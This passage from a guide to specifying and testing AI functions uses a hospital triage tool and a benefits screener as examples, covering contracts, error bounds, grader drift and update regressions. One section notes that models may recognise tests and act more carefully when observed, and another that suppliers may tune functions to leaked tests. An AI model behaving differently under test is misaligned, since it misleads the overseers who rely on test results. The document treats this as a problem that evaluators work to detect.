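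The contract also includes a *drift score* between 0 and 1, meant to give early warning. It combines the weighted share of constraints that the agent is violating with the distance between its recent and baseline mixes of actions. That distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives default weights of 0.6 for violations and 0.4 for distance.

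Suppose the assistant used to ask for a document in 80% of its actions and call a caseworker in 20%, and the split is now 60% to 40%. The distance between the two splits is about 0.035. If the assistant is also violating one of ten equally weighted constraints, the score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.035, or about 0.074. Calling caseworkers twice as often adds only 0.014 to the score, so an agency that cares about such a change should set a limit on it directly.

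The experiments support the method less than their headline figures suggest. Seven models gave financial advice in 420 conversations of six turns each. In half of these, the model saw the contract's rules, and software monitored it and asked for corrections. One of the seven, GPT-4o-mini, also judged every reply, including its own. Bhardwaj reports that 88% to 100% of hard constraints held under the contracts, but these figures are averages over constraints and turns. Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 hard violations per conversation, though a single one is supposed to count as a breach, and it still scored 0.908 out of 1 on the paper's overall reliability index. The contracts significantly improved compliance with hard constraints for two of the seven models.

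The judge found about six soft violations per conversation with a contract and 0.1 without one. Bhardwaj attributes this to contracts making hidden violations visible, but also writes that the same evaluator examined both sets of conversations. If so, the models broke the soft rules more often when they could see them. Bhardwaj and colleagues later conceded that the comparison shows the value of having a measuring instrument, since the setup ensured that agents without contracts had almost no soft violations. They also say that their new experiments don't estimate any of the quantities in the earlier paper's theorem that contracts keep drift bounded. In the original test, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then doubled by the twelfth, when the test ended.

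What survives is the definition. It obliges the parties to say which failures they can tolerate, for how long and how often.

### Accepting a class of outcomes

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, is more concerned with how an organisation writes and maintains a contract. The method divides each contract into five parts:

| Part | For the triage function (invented) |
|---|---|
| Context and preconditions | The scan is readable and the hospital's patient records are available |
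| Inputs | One referral letter |
| Acceptable outcomes | "Urgent", "routine", or a request for a nurse to read the letter |
| Verdict | How a tester decides whether the result was acceptable |
| Operating envelope | Limits on time and cost, and absolute prohibitions |

*Agent Contracts* (2026) centres its contracts on limits on time and resources. These limits are a minor part of a contract for a critical function, because an answer can meet them and still be wrong.

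Any outcome in the acceptable set will do. This suits systems whose wording varies, and it makes declining to decide a legitimate result. Song distinguishes three ways of declining: an agent *abstains* when evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, *escalates* when a responsible person should decide, and asks the user to *clarify* when the request is ambiguous. If the log doesn't distinguish between them, nobody can tell whether the agent declined because of the data, the risk or the question.

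Song also insists that missing evidence is different from a confirmed negative. In one example, a small program divides 600 kilowatts of electricity demand between two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts to spare, and the record for the other is missing. A common programming shortcut treats the missing number as zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts that may not exist. The version written to the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the site whose record is missing. When the second site really has no spare capacity, both versions correctly report the shortage. A benefits screener that treats a failed search of employment records as "no employment" would make the same mistake.

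An agent that is allowed to abstain can meet any safety target by abstaining every time. Song therefore counts *avoidable abstentions*, where the agent had the evidence and authority to decide, and sets a limit on them too.

For safety rules, Song requires every test case to pass in all of several repeated runs, usually three to five, and reports results for each kind of situation separately. In an invented example, an edited prompt raises the overall pass rate of a system that moderates product reviews from 91% to 93.5%, but the system now publishes 3 of the 20 test reviews that contain personal data. The edit would be approved on the overall pass rate, but it fails the separate safety requirement. Song has not yet tested the method in a controlled study.

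The most useful idea here for a stability guarantee is that Song's contract describes only required behaviour and never mentions the prompt, the model or the tools. The supplier can replace all of them, and the contract still determines whether the replacement is acceptable.

### How guarantees combine

Many functions are chains of steps. The triage system might scan a letter, extract the symptoms, look up the patient, apply a guideline and assign a label. If each of the five steps succeeds on 99% of letters and their failures are independent, all five succeed on about 95.1% of letters (0.99⁵).

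Without independence, the answer lies anywhere from 95% to 99%. The worst case is that the five steps fail on different letters, so that their 1% failure rates add up to 5%. The best case is that they all fail on the same 1%. The general formula for *m* steps with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ is

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) ≤ probability that all succeed ≤ smallest *p*ᵢ.

When the steps are reliable, the range is narrow and multiplying their success rates gives nearly the worst case. The range widens quickly as the steps become less reliable. Bhardwaj considers five agents that each succeed 95% of the time, with four handoffs that each work 98% of the time. Multiplying gives an overall success rate of 71%, while the formula gives a range of 67% to 95%. For four steps that each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

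Dependent errors are far more harmful when one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the hospital adds a second AI reader, and each reader misses 1% of the hospital's 5,000 urgent letters a year. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same letter about once every two years, but if they always miss the same letters, the second reader catches nothing and 50 patients a year still wait.

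*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measured how often this happens. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored the results with fixed code instead of using a model as judge. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B and passed its work to the second. Each row below covers 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, when either did |
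|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% |
| Model from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% |

If two copies of one model failed independently, both would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Part of the gap could come from the first agent's bad work misleading the second, but agents that never saw each other's work also tended to fail together. Using a different model reduced the association between the agents' failures in all three arrangements the researchers tried. Once the models differed, changing the vendor as well had no consistent effect. The 73.6% is lower than the 79.4% largely because the smaller model often failed alone.

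These were mid-sized models that failed more than a third of the time, which no hospital would accept. A further test used the stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent and had failure rates closer to useful ones. The first agent failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks and the second on 113. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on about two of the same tasks, but they did so on 33. Bad handoffs may explain some of these joint failures. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to medical letters, but the evidence is strong enough that nobody should multiply two miss rates without checking that the misses are independent.

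To check this, the operator can run both readers on the same letters and count how often both miss. For a chain, the operator can run the whole chain and count the successes. With only partial data, it can still calculate a minimum success rate without assuming independence. In one arrangement of four agents, all four succeeded on 53.3% of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated a guaranteed minimum of 24.6% from the results for single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding the results for groups of three. They warn against using a standard statistical model of dependence to make up for the missing data. In a simulation designed to mislead such a model, the lower bound it produced was above the true value in 198 of 200 trials with 2,000 tasks each, and more data made it worse. Their own guarantee no longer holds when the tasks, the models or the arrangement change, so an operator has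 to measure again after each upgrade.

### Properties that protect rights

The agency's specification for the benefits screener has to cover not only the number of errors but also who bears them, whether an update treats similar applicants differently, and what counts as a reason for referral.

**Group error rates.** The Amsterdam figures showed that groups can be close on one measure and far apart on another. This is hard to avoid when real problems are more common in one group. Suppose 10% of applications from group A and 20% from group B have real problems, and the screener refers 60% of problem applications and 4% of sound ones in both groups. For every 1,000 applications from A, it makes 60 justified referrals and 36 wrongful ones, so 37.5% of referrals are wrong. For B, it makes 120 justified referrals and 32 wrongful ones, so 21% are wrong. To equalise the share of referrals that are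 wrong while keeping wrongful referral rates equal, the screener would have to catch more than twice the proportion of problem cases in A as in B.

Two people in the same circumstances should get the same treatment, even if one applied before an update and the other after it. The agency can test this by running last quarter's applications through both versions, and it can set a limit on how many decisions may change.

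**Stable reasons.** If an applicant is told to supply a missing payslip and does so, the screener should not then refer the application for a different problem that was there all along. The agency can publish a list of permitted grounds and require the screener to include one with each referral. But the ground a language model gives may not be what produced the decision, so the agency should also test it by correcting the named fact and running the application again. If the application is still referred, the stated ground was not the whole reason.

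These promises can conflict. The agency might close the gap between the groups by requiring a higher risk score before it refers someone from group B. Then two applicants with the same score get different treatment because of their group, which may itself be unlawful.

A promise of stability conflicts more sharply with correcting an old injustice. Suppose the current screener wrongly refers 4.0% of sound applications from group A and 6.5% of the 30,000 from group B. Lowering B's rate to 5.0% requires changing at least 450 decisions. If the agency has promised to change no more than 1% of decisions on those applications, or 300, it cannot do this without breaking its promise. A promise to keep the same reasons for decisions can also prevent the correction. If the gap arises because the screener treats a short address history as suspicious, and people in B have moved more recently, the agency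 has to stop using that reason. DWP faced a mild version of this choice when it decided to retrain a model that referred non-UK nationals more often.

If the old version is unfair, a promise to keep the new version's behaviour close to it preserves the unfairness. The agency can avoid this by limiting change in one direction only. The new version may stop referring any number of sound applications, but it may start referring only very few of those that the old version let through. This limit also prevents the agency from closing the gap by wrongly referring more people from group A. It does not help people the old version has already harmed, who need somebody to reopen their cases.

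### Two full specifications

The specifications below combine these pieces. All the numbers are invented. The number of cases the hospital and agency must sample is a matter for acceptance testing.

| Clause | Triage function |
|---|---|
| Inputs | All referral letters to the hospital |
| Acceptable outcomes | "Urgent", "routine" or "nurse to read" |
| When a nurse must read | Missing page, unreadable scan, or a format not tested at acceptance |
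| Missed urgent letters | At most 1% marked routine, and at most 0.3 percentage points above the baseline of 0.5% |
| False alarms | At most 10% of routine letters marked urgent |
| Abstentions | At most 5% of all letters passed to a nurse |
| Listed cases | 200 clearly urgent letters, none marked routine in any of five runs |
| Rules never broken | The function never alters or deletes a letter; the surrounding software treats any unexpected output as "nurse to read" |
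| Evidence | Every month, doctors who cannot see the labels reread a random sample that includes routine letters |
| Changes | Before any planned change to the model, instructions, documents, tools or serving stack takes effect, the supplier reruns the listed cases and compares results with the baseline |
| Period and consequence | 12 months from acceptance; on breach, nurses read every letter |

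The limit tied to the baseline allows a miss rate of up to 0.8%, so it is the stricter of the two at first. But without the fixed limit, three small increases could raise the rate from 0.5% to 1.4% if the parties accept a new baseline after each update.

The limit on abstentions also alerts the hospital to changes in its letters before patients are harmed. If a clinic that writes in shorthand starts sending a fifth of the letters, the function has to pass all of that clinic's letters to nurses and quickly exceeds the 5% limit.

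| Clause | Benefits screener |
|---|---|
| Inputs | All new applications from groups A and B |
| Acceptable outcomes | Refer with a stated ground, let through, or ask a caseworker to obtain missing evidence |
| Missing evidence | A failed search or absent record is never a ground for referral |
| Group error rates | At most 5% of sound applications referred in each group, with a gap below 2 percentage points |
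| Usefulness | At least 60% of applications with real grounds referred |
| Abstentions | At most 5% of either group's applications passed to a caseworker for missing evidence |
| Like cases | After an update, at most 0.5% of the sound applications that the old version let through become referrals; no limit on sound applications that it stops referring |
| Reasons | One ground from a published list; in at least 95% of test pairs, correcting the named fact removes the referral; the agency must approve any new ground |
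| Rule never broken | The screener never refuses, reduces or suspends a payment |
| Evidence | Every quarter, caseworkers who cannot see the results examine a random sample from each group, including applications let through |
| Changes | Before any planned change takes effect, the supplier runs last quarter's applications through both versions |
| Period and consequence | 12 months from acceptance; on breach, the agency stops automatic referrals |

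The abstention limit applies to each group because a request for more evidence also delays a payment. Without this limit, the screener could meet the limit on wrongful referrals by sending most of group B's difficult cases to caseworkers.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Software engineers have long observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its visible behaviours, including those its specification doesn't cover. Suppose the triage function adds a short summary to each letter and happens to put the most serious symptom first, so busy nurses learn to read only the first line. If an update changes the order, nurses will start to miss serious symptoms, even though the function still meets every limit in the specification.

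*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. The study used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and tested prompts that stated some and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, but this behaviour was less stable than behaviour the prompt had specified. Between versions of the same model family, 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. These models are now old, and newer ones may guess unstated requirements better, but a developer still has no reason to preserve behaviour that no customer has mentioned.

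Writing every requirement into the prompt is a poor remedy, because Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19% as they added requirements. But a requirement can be in the specification without being in the prompt. If the function already puts the worst symptom first, the hospital can leave the prompt unchanged and add a test for the order of symptoms.

This works only for habits that somebody has noticed. Song acknowledges that passing every test does not rule out a failure that the contract omitted. The hospital can ask nurses how they use the output and let them try a new version before it takes over. It can also insist on the same files for longer, though it then keeps the old version's mistakes too. And it can store the function's complete outputs from the acceptance period, including summaries, as part of the baseline. If a nurse complains that the summaries have become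 less useful, the hospital can compare the new ones with the old, even though no clause covers them.

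## Testing a function before it is accepted

Suppose the hospital tests its triage function on 299 urgent letters and the function marks one of them routine. That is a miss rate of 0.33%, well below the 1% limit. But a function that misses 1% of urgent letters in the long run would do at least this well in about one test in five, so the result is only weak evidence that the function meets the limit.

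### From a limit to a pass rule

A pass rule has to allow for luck, usually by calculating an *upper confidence bound*, the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with the test result. The function is accepted only if this bound is below the limit. At 95% confidence, a function whose true miss rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. One miss in 299 letters gives an upper bound of about 1.6%, so the function does not pass a 1% limit, although its observed miss rate is about 0.33%.

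The same reasoning gives the number of letters the hospital needs. A function that misses 1% of urgent letters gets all *n* of them right with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 letters without a miss are enough. If the hospital allows one miss, it must add the probability of exactly one miss, which is *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The total first falls below 5% at *n* = 473.

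| Misses permitted | Urgent letters needed | Chance that a function with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 17 | about 2,550 | 90% |

The small tests protect patients just as well as the large one, but they usually reject a function that is twice as good as it needs to be. A supplier confident in its product should therefore prefer the large test.

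The hospital has to fix the number of letters and the number of permitted misses before the test starts. If it lets the supplier try three times, with fresh letters each time, a function exactly at the limit has up to a 14% chance of passing at least once.

Only urgent letters count towards these totals. One letter in ten is urgent, so a random sample with 2,550 urgent letters contains about 25,500 letters, half a year's supply. The hospital could save work by using only letters that nurses marked urgent at the time, but this would leave out the urgent letters that nurses missed, which are probably among the hardest. It can find some of those by checking which patients whose letters were marked routine later came in as emergencies.

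Even the large test measures the baseline only roughly. If the function misses 13 of 2,550 letters, its observed miss rate is 0.51%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27% to 0.87%. The specification allows a rise of only 0.3 percentage points, so two separate tests of this size could not reliably detect a breach. Running the old and new versions on the same letters detects a breach more reliably.

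### Measuring a gap between groups

The benefits agency needs to show that the wrongful referral rates of groups A and B differ by less than 2 percentage points. Suppose both rates, *p*, are near 5% and the agency tests *n* sound applications from each group. The 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a margin of 1 point, *n* has to be 1.96² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 3,650 sound applications per group. The screener then passes if the measured gap is below about 1 point. If the measured gap is 1.4 points, the true gap could be from 0.4 to 2.4 points, and the agency can't tell whether the screener meets the limit. Halving the margin would take four times as many applications.

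The agency doesn't know in advance which applications are sound. If 10% of applications from A and 20% from B have real problems, it needs about 8,600 applications in total, and having caseworkers examine them all would be expensive. Instead, the agency can run the screener on all 8,600 and have caseworkers examine every referral, which is enough to find all the wrongful ones. They would also examine a random sample of the applications the screener let through, to estimate how many of those were sound. With the 60% catch rate from the earlier example, there would be about 1,160 referrals. Adding 400 applications that were let through from each group brings the total to about 2,000 files, and the margin of error barely grows. Caseworkers should receive the files mixed together, without the screener's results.

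### Repeated runs and separate cases

The triage specification lists 200 clearly urgent letters that the function must get right in all five runs. A perfect score means 1,000 correct answers, but because they come from only 200 different letters, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.5%. With 1,000 different letters it would be 0.3%. The 1.5% bound applies only to letters as clearly urgent as these.

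How much a repeated run adds depends on why the function fails. Real functions fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, the function always misses the same 1% of letters, and rerunning letters adds nothing to what the hospital knows about its miss rate. At the other, the function has a 1% chance of missing any letter on any run, and a rerun is as informative as a new letter.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two kinds of variation with a standard formula. For *N* cases and *R* runs of each, the variance of the overall score is

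(*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*,

where *B* is the variation between cases and *W* the variation between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only the second term, while more cases reduce both.

To estimate *W*, the tester takes each case's failure rate *f*, calculates *f*(1 − *f*) × *R*/(*R* − 1) and averages the results. *B* is the variance of the failure rates minus *W*/*R*. Suppose the hospital runs the function five times on each of 1,000 urgent letters. The function never misses 986 of them, misses ten once each and four every time, so the overall miss rate is 0.6%. Each letter missed once contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 5/4, or 0.2, and the others contribute nothing, so *W* is 0.002. The variance of the failure rates is about 0.0044, so *B* is about 0.0040.

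| Calculation for 1,000 letters | Standard error of the miss rate |
|---|---|
| One run of each letter | 0.24 points |
| Five runs of each letter | 0.21 points |
| Unlimited runs of each letter | 0.20 points |
| Five runs, wrongly treated as 5,000 letters | 0.11 points |

Zhou and colleagues found much the same pattern when they gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each. In about 80% of cases, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Treating every run as a separate problem made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14%. These figures come from one kind of task at a low temperature, and repetition would help more where answers vary more.

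The same shortcut made the intervals about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only those 99 problems. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics, from February 2026, calls performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalised accuracy*. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalised accuracy. A regression suite measures benchmark accuracy, but the hospital's promise about next year's letters concerns generalised accuracy.

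NIST also found that scores on two tasks can have the same average but vary in different ways. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and questions about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs of the same problem but more from one problem to another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between runs prediction variance and the variation between problems data variance.

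Repeats are still worthwhile when cases are expensive and runs are cheap. According to Zhou and colleagues, the most economical number of runs per case is √(*W*/*B* × cost of a case / cost of a run). In the hospital's example, *W*/*B* is about 0.5, so if having doctors label a letter costs 100 times as much as running the function once, each letter should get about seven runs. Two or three runs are enough for the initial estimate of *W* and *B*.

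### AgentAssay's three verdicts

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this kind of statistics into a tool for testing agents. The tool calculates a confidence interval for the agent's success rate and compares it with the required threshold. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is *inconclusive*.

In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs, 83% after 100 and just over 85% after 200. Only the 200-run result is a pass, although the observed success rate is the same in all three. By the same logic, one miss in 299 letters is inconclusive for the triage function. It doesn't prove that the function is unsafe, but the hospital shouldn't put the function into service on that evidence.

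AgentAssay can reduce the number of runs needed by using Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which updates a score after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In another of Bhardwaj's examples, the test distinguishes a 90% success rate from an 80% one. Each success moves the score 0.12 towards a pass, and each failure moves it 0.69 towards a fail. The agent passes when the score reaches 2.25 on the passing side, for which 20 straight successes from the start are enough, and fails when it reaches 2.89 on the failing side. A tester who recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after each run, and stops as soon as the interval looks good, loses the 95% guarantee.

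Bhardwaj compared methods on three tasks, including customer support and writing code, using four models. A fixed test used 100 runs and cost $0.287 on average. The sequential test used 22 runs and cost $0.064, or 78% less. But every agent passed every run, so the sequential test always stopped at the same point. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, Bhardwaj expects the sequential test to need about 52 runs instead of 109.

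The hospital would save even less. A sequential test to distinguish a 0.5% miss rate from a 1% one, with the same error rates as the large test above, requires 574 urgent letters even if the function misses none, and each miss adds about 138. If the function's true miss rate is 0.5%, the test would take about 1,500 urgent letters on average instead of 2,550.

AgentAssay also reduces each run to a *fingerprint* of 14 numbers that describe, for example, the tools used, the length of the output and the cost. Bhardwaj reports that tests on fingerprints had 86% power, meaning they detected a change 86% of the time, whereas pass/fail tests had none. This comparison is misleading because Bhardwaj had not introduced any faults and success rates stayed at 100%, so the pass/fail tests had no failures to detect. The differences in behaviour that the fingerprints detected may have been harmless. The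 paper also gives the 86% figure as 79% and 80% in other places.

Bhardwaj's claim of a 100% saving depends on reusing recorded runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can't work for a new version, which has no recorded runs yet. The tool's three verdicts are useful and rest on well-established statistics, but evidence that it catches real faults is still missing. Bhardwaj was preparing experiments with deliberate faults.

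### Consistency across repeats and variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested how reliably leading models handle tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or sorting a list. The researchers wrote four versions of each of 136 tasks, changing names, layout or the order of clauses without making the task harder. Each of 18 models answered every version six times.

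The strictest score is the estimated chance that a model gets all four versions of a task right on four attempts each, 16 answers in all. A single mistake in the model's 24 answers to a task lowers its score for that task to one third.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
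| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on the strict measure. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures concentrate on particular prompts. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong every time, and the other half from prompts it got right only on some runs.

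Failing one version of a task was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. When a task caused the 12 best models any trouble, usually only one version of it was to blame. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though the researchers had checked that it was clear. A test with a single wording could easily miss such a fault.

These scores do not predict a triage function's miss rate. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had already caused at least one model to fail, so the test is much harder than a random sample of everyday requests. Most of the tested models came out after prompt collection ended, so the results are less likely to merely reflect the weaknesses of the models used to select the prompts.

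The hospital can apply the same method to its 200 listed letters by writing three variants of each that should not affect urgency, for instance with another patient's name or with the paragraphs in a different order, and running each several times. It should include scanned letters, because errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. More reasoning did little to fix these visual errors. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 points on visual ones.

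### Who grades the answers

A program can compare the label "urgent" with a doctor's label, but the doctor may be wrong. The people who took Humanity's First Exam got about 9% of the final tasks wrong, although these were supposed to be easy. If doctors mislabel 1% of letters, their labels aren't accurate enough to measure a miss rate of 0.5%. At least two doctors should therefore read each letter independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

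Summaries and explanations have no single right answer, so judging them takes either expert readers, who are slow and expensive, or a second language model. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. They then had another model, Claude Fable 5.2, review the answers Gemini had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that Gemini seldom marked correct answers wrong, but it doesn't show whether Gemini passed wrong answers, because the review did not cover the answers it had passed.

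Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to use an imperfect grader without losing the statistical guarantee. Experts first label a small sample, which the AI grader also grades. This gives the grader's detection rate *d*, the share of bad outputs it flags, and its false-flag rate *f*, the share of good outputs it flags. If the limit on bad outputs is *L*, a function exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of

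*f* + (*d* − *f*) × *L*.

The function passes if its flagged share is below this figure by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty about *d* and *f*.

Suppose at most 5% of the triage function's summaries may omit a serious symptom. The grader flags 90% of bad summaries and 4% of good ones, so the flagged share at the limit is 8.3%, and nearly half of the flags are false. Using the formula with 1,000 expert labels, 50 of them for bad summaries, and 10,000 AI grades gives these results:

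| Evidence | Highest estimated share of bad summaries that passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 expert labels alone | 3.9% |
| Adding 10,000 AI grades, with 4% false flags | 3.7% |
| Adding 10,000 AI grades, with 1% false flags | 4.2% |

A higher figure is better because it means the test can approve more of the functions that meet the limit. Adding 10,000 grades from the first grader makes the test slightly worse than using the experts' labels alone. Feng and colleagues prove that their method helps only if the grader is good enough, and the hospital can calculate whether it is before paying for the grades.

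### When the grader changes

An AI grader is also a model that somebody can update. Suppose the hospital's grader gave the summaries an average of 4.2 out of 5 in March and gives new ones an average of 3.9 in October. The summaries may have become worse, or the grader may have become stricter. If the hospital kept the March summaries, it can use the October grader to score them again. If they now average 3.9 too, the drop is probably due to a change in the grader.

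*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how three open models graded the same research proposals before and after an upgrade. The Qwen upgrade made the grader clearly more lenient, contrary to the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific and sensible justification for each score, so someone reading only the justifications would have noticed nothing wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five grader updates it examined changed how severely the graders marked essays, in no consistent direction.

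Zhang and Yang distinguish three faults, each with its own remedy:

- If all scores move up or down together, the tester can adjust the scale.
- If the ranking changes, no adjustment of the old scores will restore it, so the tester has to grade everything again.
- If the grader no longer tells good work from bad, the tester should not use it.

One proposal is to test a new grader with about 200 grades on a set of known examples before it scores anything important. The examples have to come from the same kind of work the grader will score, because one Mistral version failed on research proposals but could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

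*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) extends this idea to continuous use. The current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled. Changes in the function cannot affect these old outputs, so if the scores move away from the human labels, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 trials. When Li instead made the grading instructions stricter, it was right in 110 of 120 trials on one dataset and all 240 on another. The fixed set needs to include every important kind of output. If it contains no shorthand letters, for example, the grader could become worse at judging them without the check detecting it.

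### Unrepresentative cases and leaked tests

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble future cases. A hospital that takes 300 letters from three clinics has less evidence than 300 independent letters would provide, because letters from one clinic tend to be alike. If letters from the same clinic have a correlation of just 0.02 in whether the function gets them right, the 300 letters are worth only about 100 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual corrections for this similarity underestimate the uncertainty when a test draws on only two to ten sources. It is better to take fewer letters from each of many clinics, and to check separately any format that could become more common.

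The best remedy is a trial alongside existing practice. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists prospective trials among the main ways to validate an AI system, along with curated test sets, simulation and expert assessment. In the hospital, nurses would sort letters as before while the function labelled the same letters without showing them the labels. Patients would face no extra risk, and the test would include unreadable scans, new clinics and the supplier's real servers. Doctors would also have to reread some letters that both the nurses and the function marked routine, since both can miss the same patient. At about 96 urgent letters a week, the smallest test would take three weeks and the largest about six months. The trial can't show how nurses will behave once they rely on the labels.

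A test also loses its value if the supplier has seen the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published tests. Testers therefore keep cases secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the rest private. NIST (2026) launched a programme in July that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, so that developers cannot train on the test.

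Test letters are harder to keep secret with a hosted model, because the hospital has to send them to the host to run the test. The hospital can forbid the host to keep the letters or train on them, but using new letters for each important test is safer. The hospital should also avoid giving the supplier detailed results for every case, since a supplier with enough feedback can tune a function to a test without ever seeing it.

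### Rare failures and models that recognise tests

Some failures are too rare for any acceptance test to measure. If a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 urgent letters with no misses. The hospital receives that many in six years. Several hospitals could combine their results if they used exactly the same configuration, but the combined miss rate would be an average over all their letters and could hide a problem at one hospital.

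Experts can look for rare failures directly by writing difficult letters, such as one that mentions chest pain only in the last line. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often they will occur, because nobody knows how common such letters are. If one miss would be catastrophic, the hospital should limit the harm in other ways, such as having a nurse read every letter that mentions chest pain. It should also be suspicious of a supplier that promises 99.99% reliability without saying how many cases it tested.

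A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Test cases can often be recognised by invented names, unusually tidy text or a dilemma that seems designed to tempt the model. Some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. This does not prove that the model changed its answer, and a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in everyday use, and a larger test of the same kind will not correct the error.

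The hospital can make its test look like ordinary work by using real letters, replacing patients' names with plausible ones instead of blanks, and sending the letters through the usual software among the day's other requests. It can then compare the results with those from the trial alongside existing practice. If the function misses 0.5% of urgent letters in the test and 1.5% in the trial, the hospital should rely on the trial figure, whether the function detected the test or the test letters were unusually easy.

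## Comparing an updated model with the one it replaces

Accuracy scores alone don't show how many new errors an updated model makes. Suppose a supplier replaces a model that gets 94% of cases right with one that gets 96% right. On 10,000 cases, errors fall by a third, from 600 to 400. The new model could have corrected 200 errors and made no new ones. It could also have corrected 500 and made 300 new ones, in which case 300 people who would have received a correct result from the old model now receive a wrong one.

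### Counting negative flips

The 300 new errors are negative flips, and the 500 corrections are *positive flips*.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,100 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 100 |

Researchers calculate the *negative flip rate* in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the flips by all cases, which gives 3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old model got right, which gives 300 out of 9,400, or 3.2%. The two rates are close when the old model was accurate and far apart when it was not, so a contract that limits negative flips has to specify which one applies. In one update that Sheng and Lu studied, the new model failed 248 of the 449 maths problems that the old one had solved. That is a flip rate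 of 55.2% by their definition but only about 5% by the other, because the test had 5,000 problems.

Yan and colleagues also compare the number of flips with the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In that case, a new model that is wrong on 4% of all cases would also be wrong on 4% of the 9,400 that the old model got right, or 376. The actual number is 300, about 80% of that, so the new model preserves the old one's correct answers only slightly better than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would.

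### Showing that a new version is no worse

The hospital wants to know whether a new version of its triage function misses more urgent letters than the old one. It is a common mistake to accept the new version because a test found no statistically significant difference, since a small test will usually fail to find a difference even if there is one.

Suppose both versions label the same 300 urgent letters. The old version misses two and the new one misses six, with five negative flips and one positive flip. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so the difference is not significant. But the observed miss rate has tripled, and a rise of that size would mean about 67 more missed patients a year. A supplier can more easily report "no significant difference" if it tests fewer letters.

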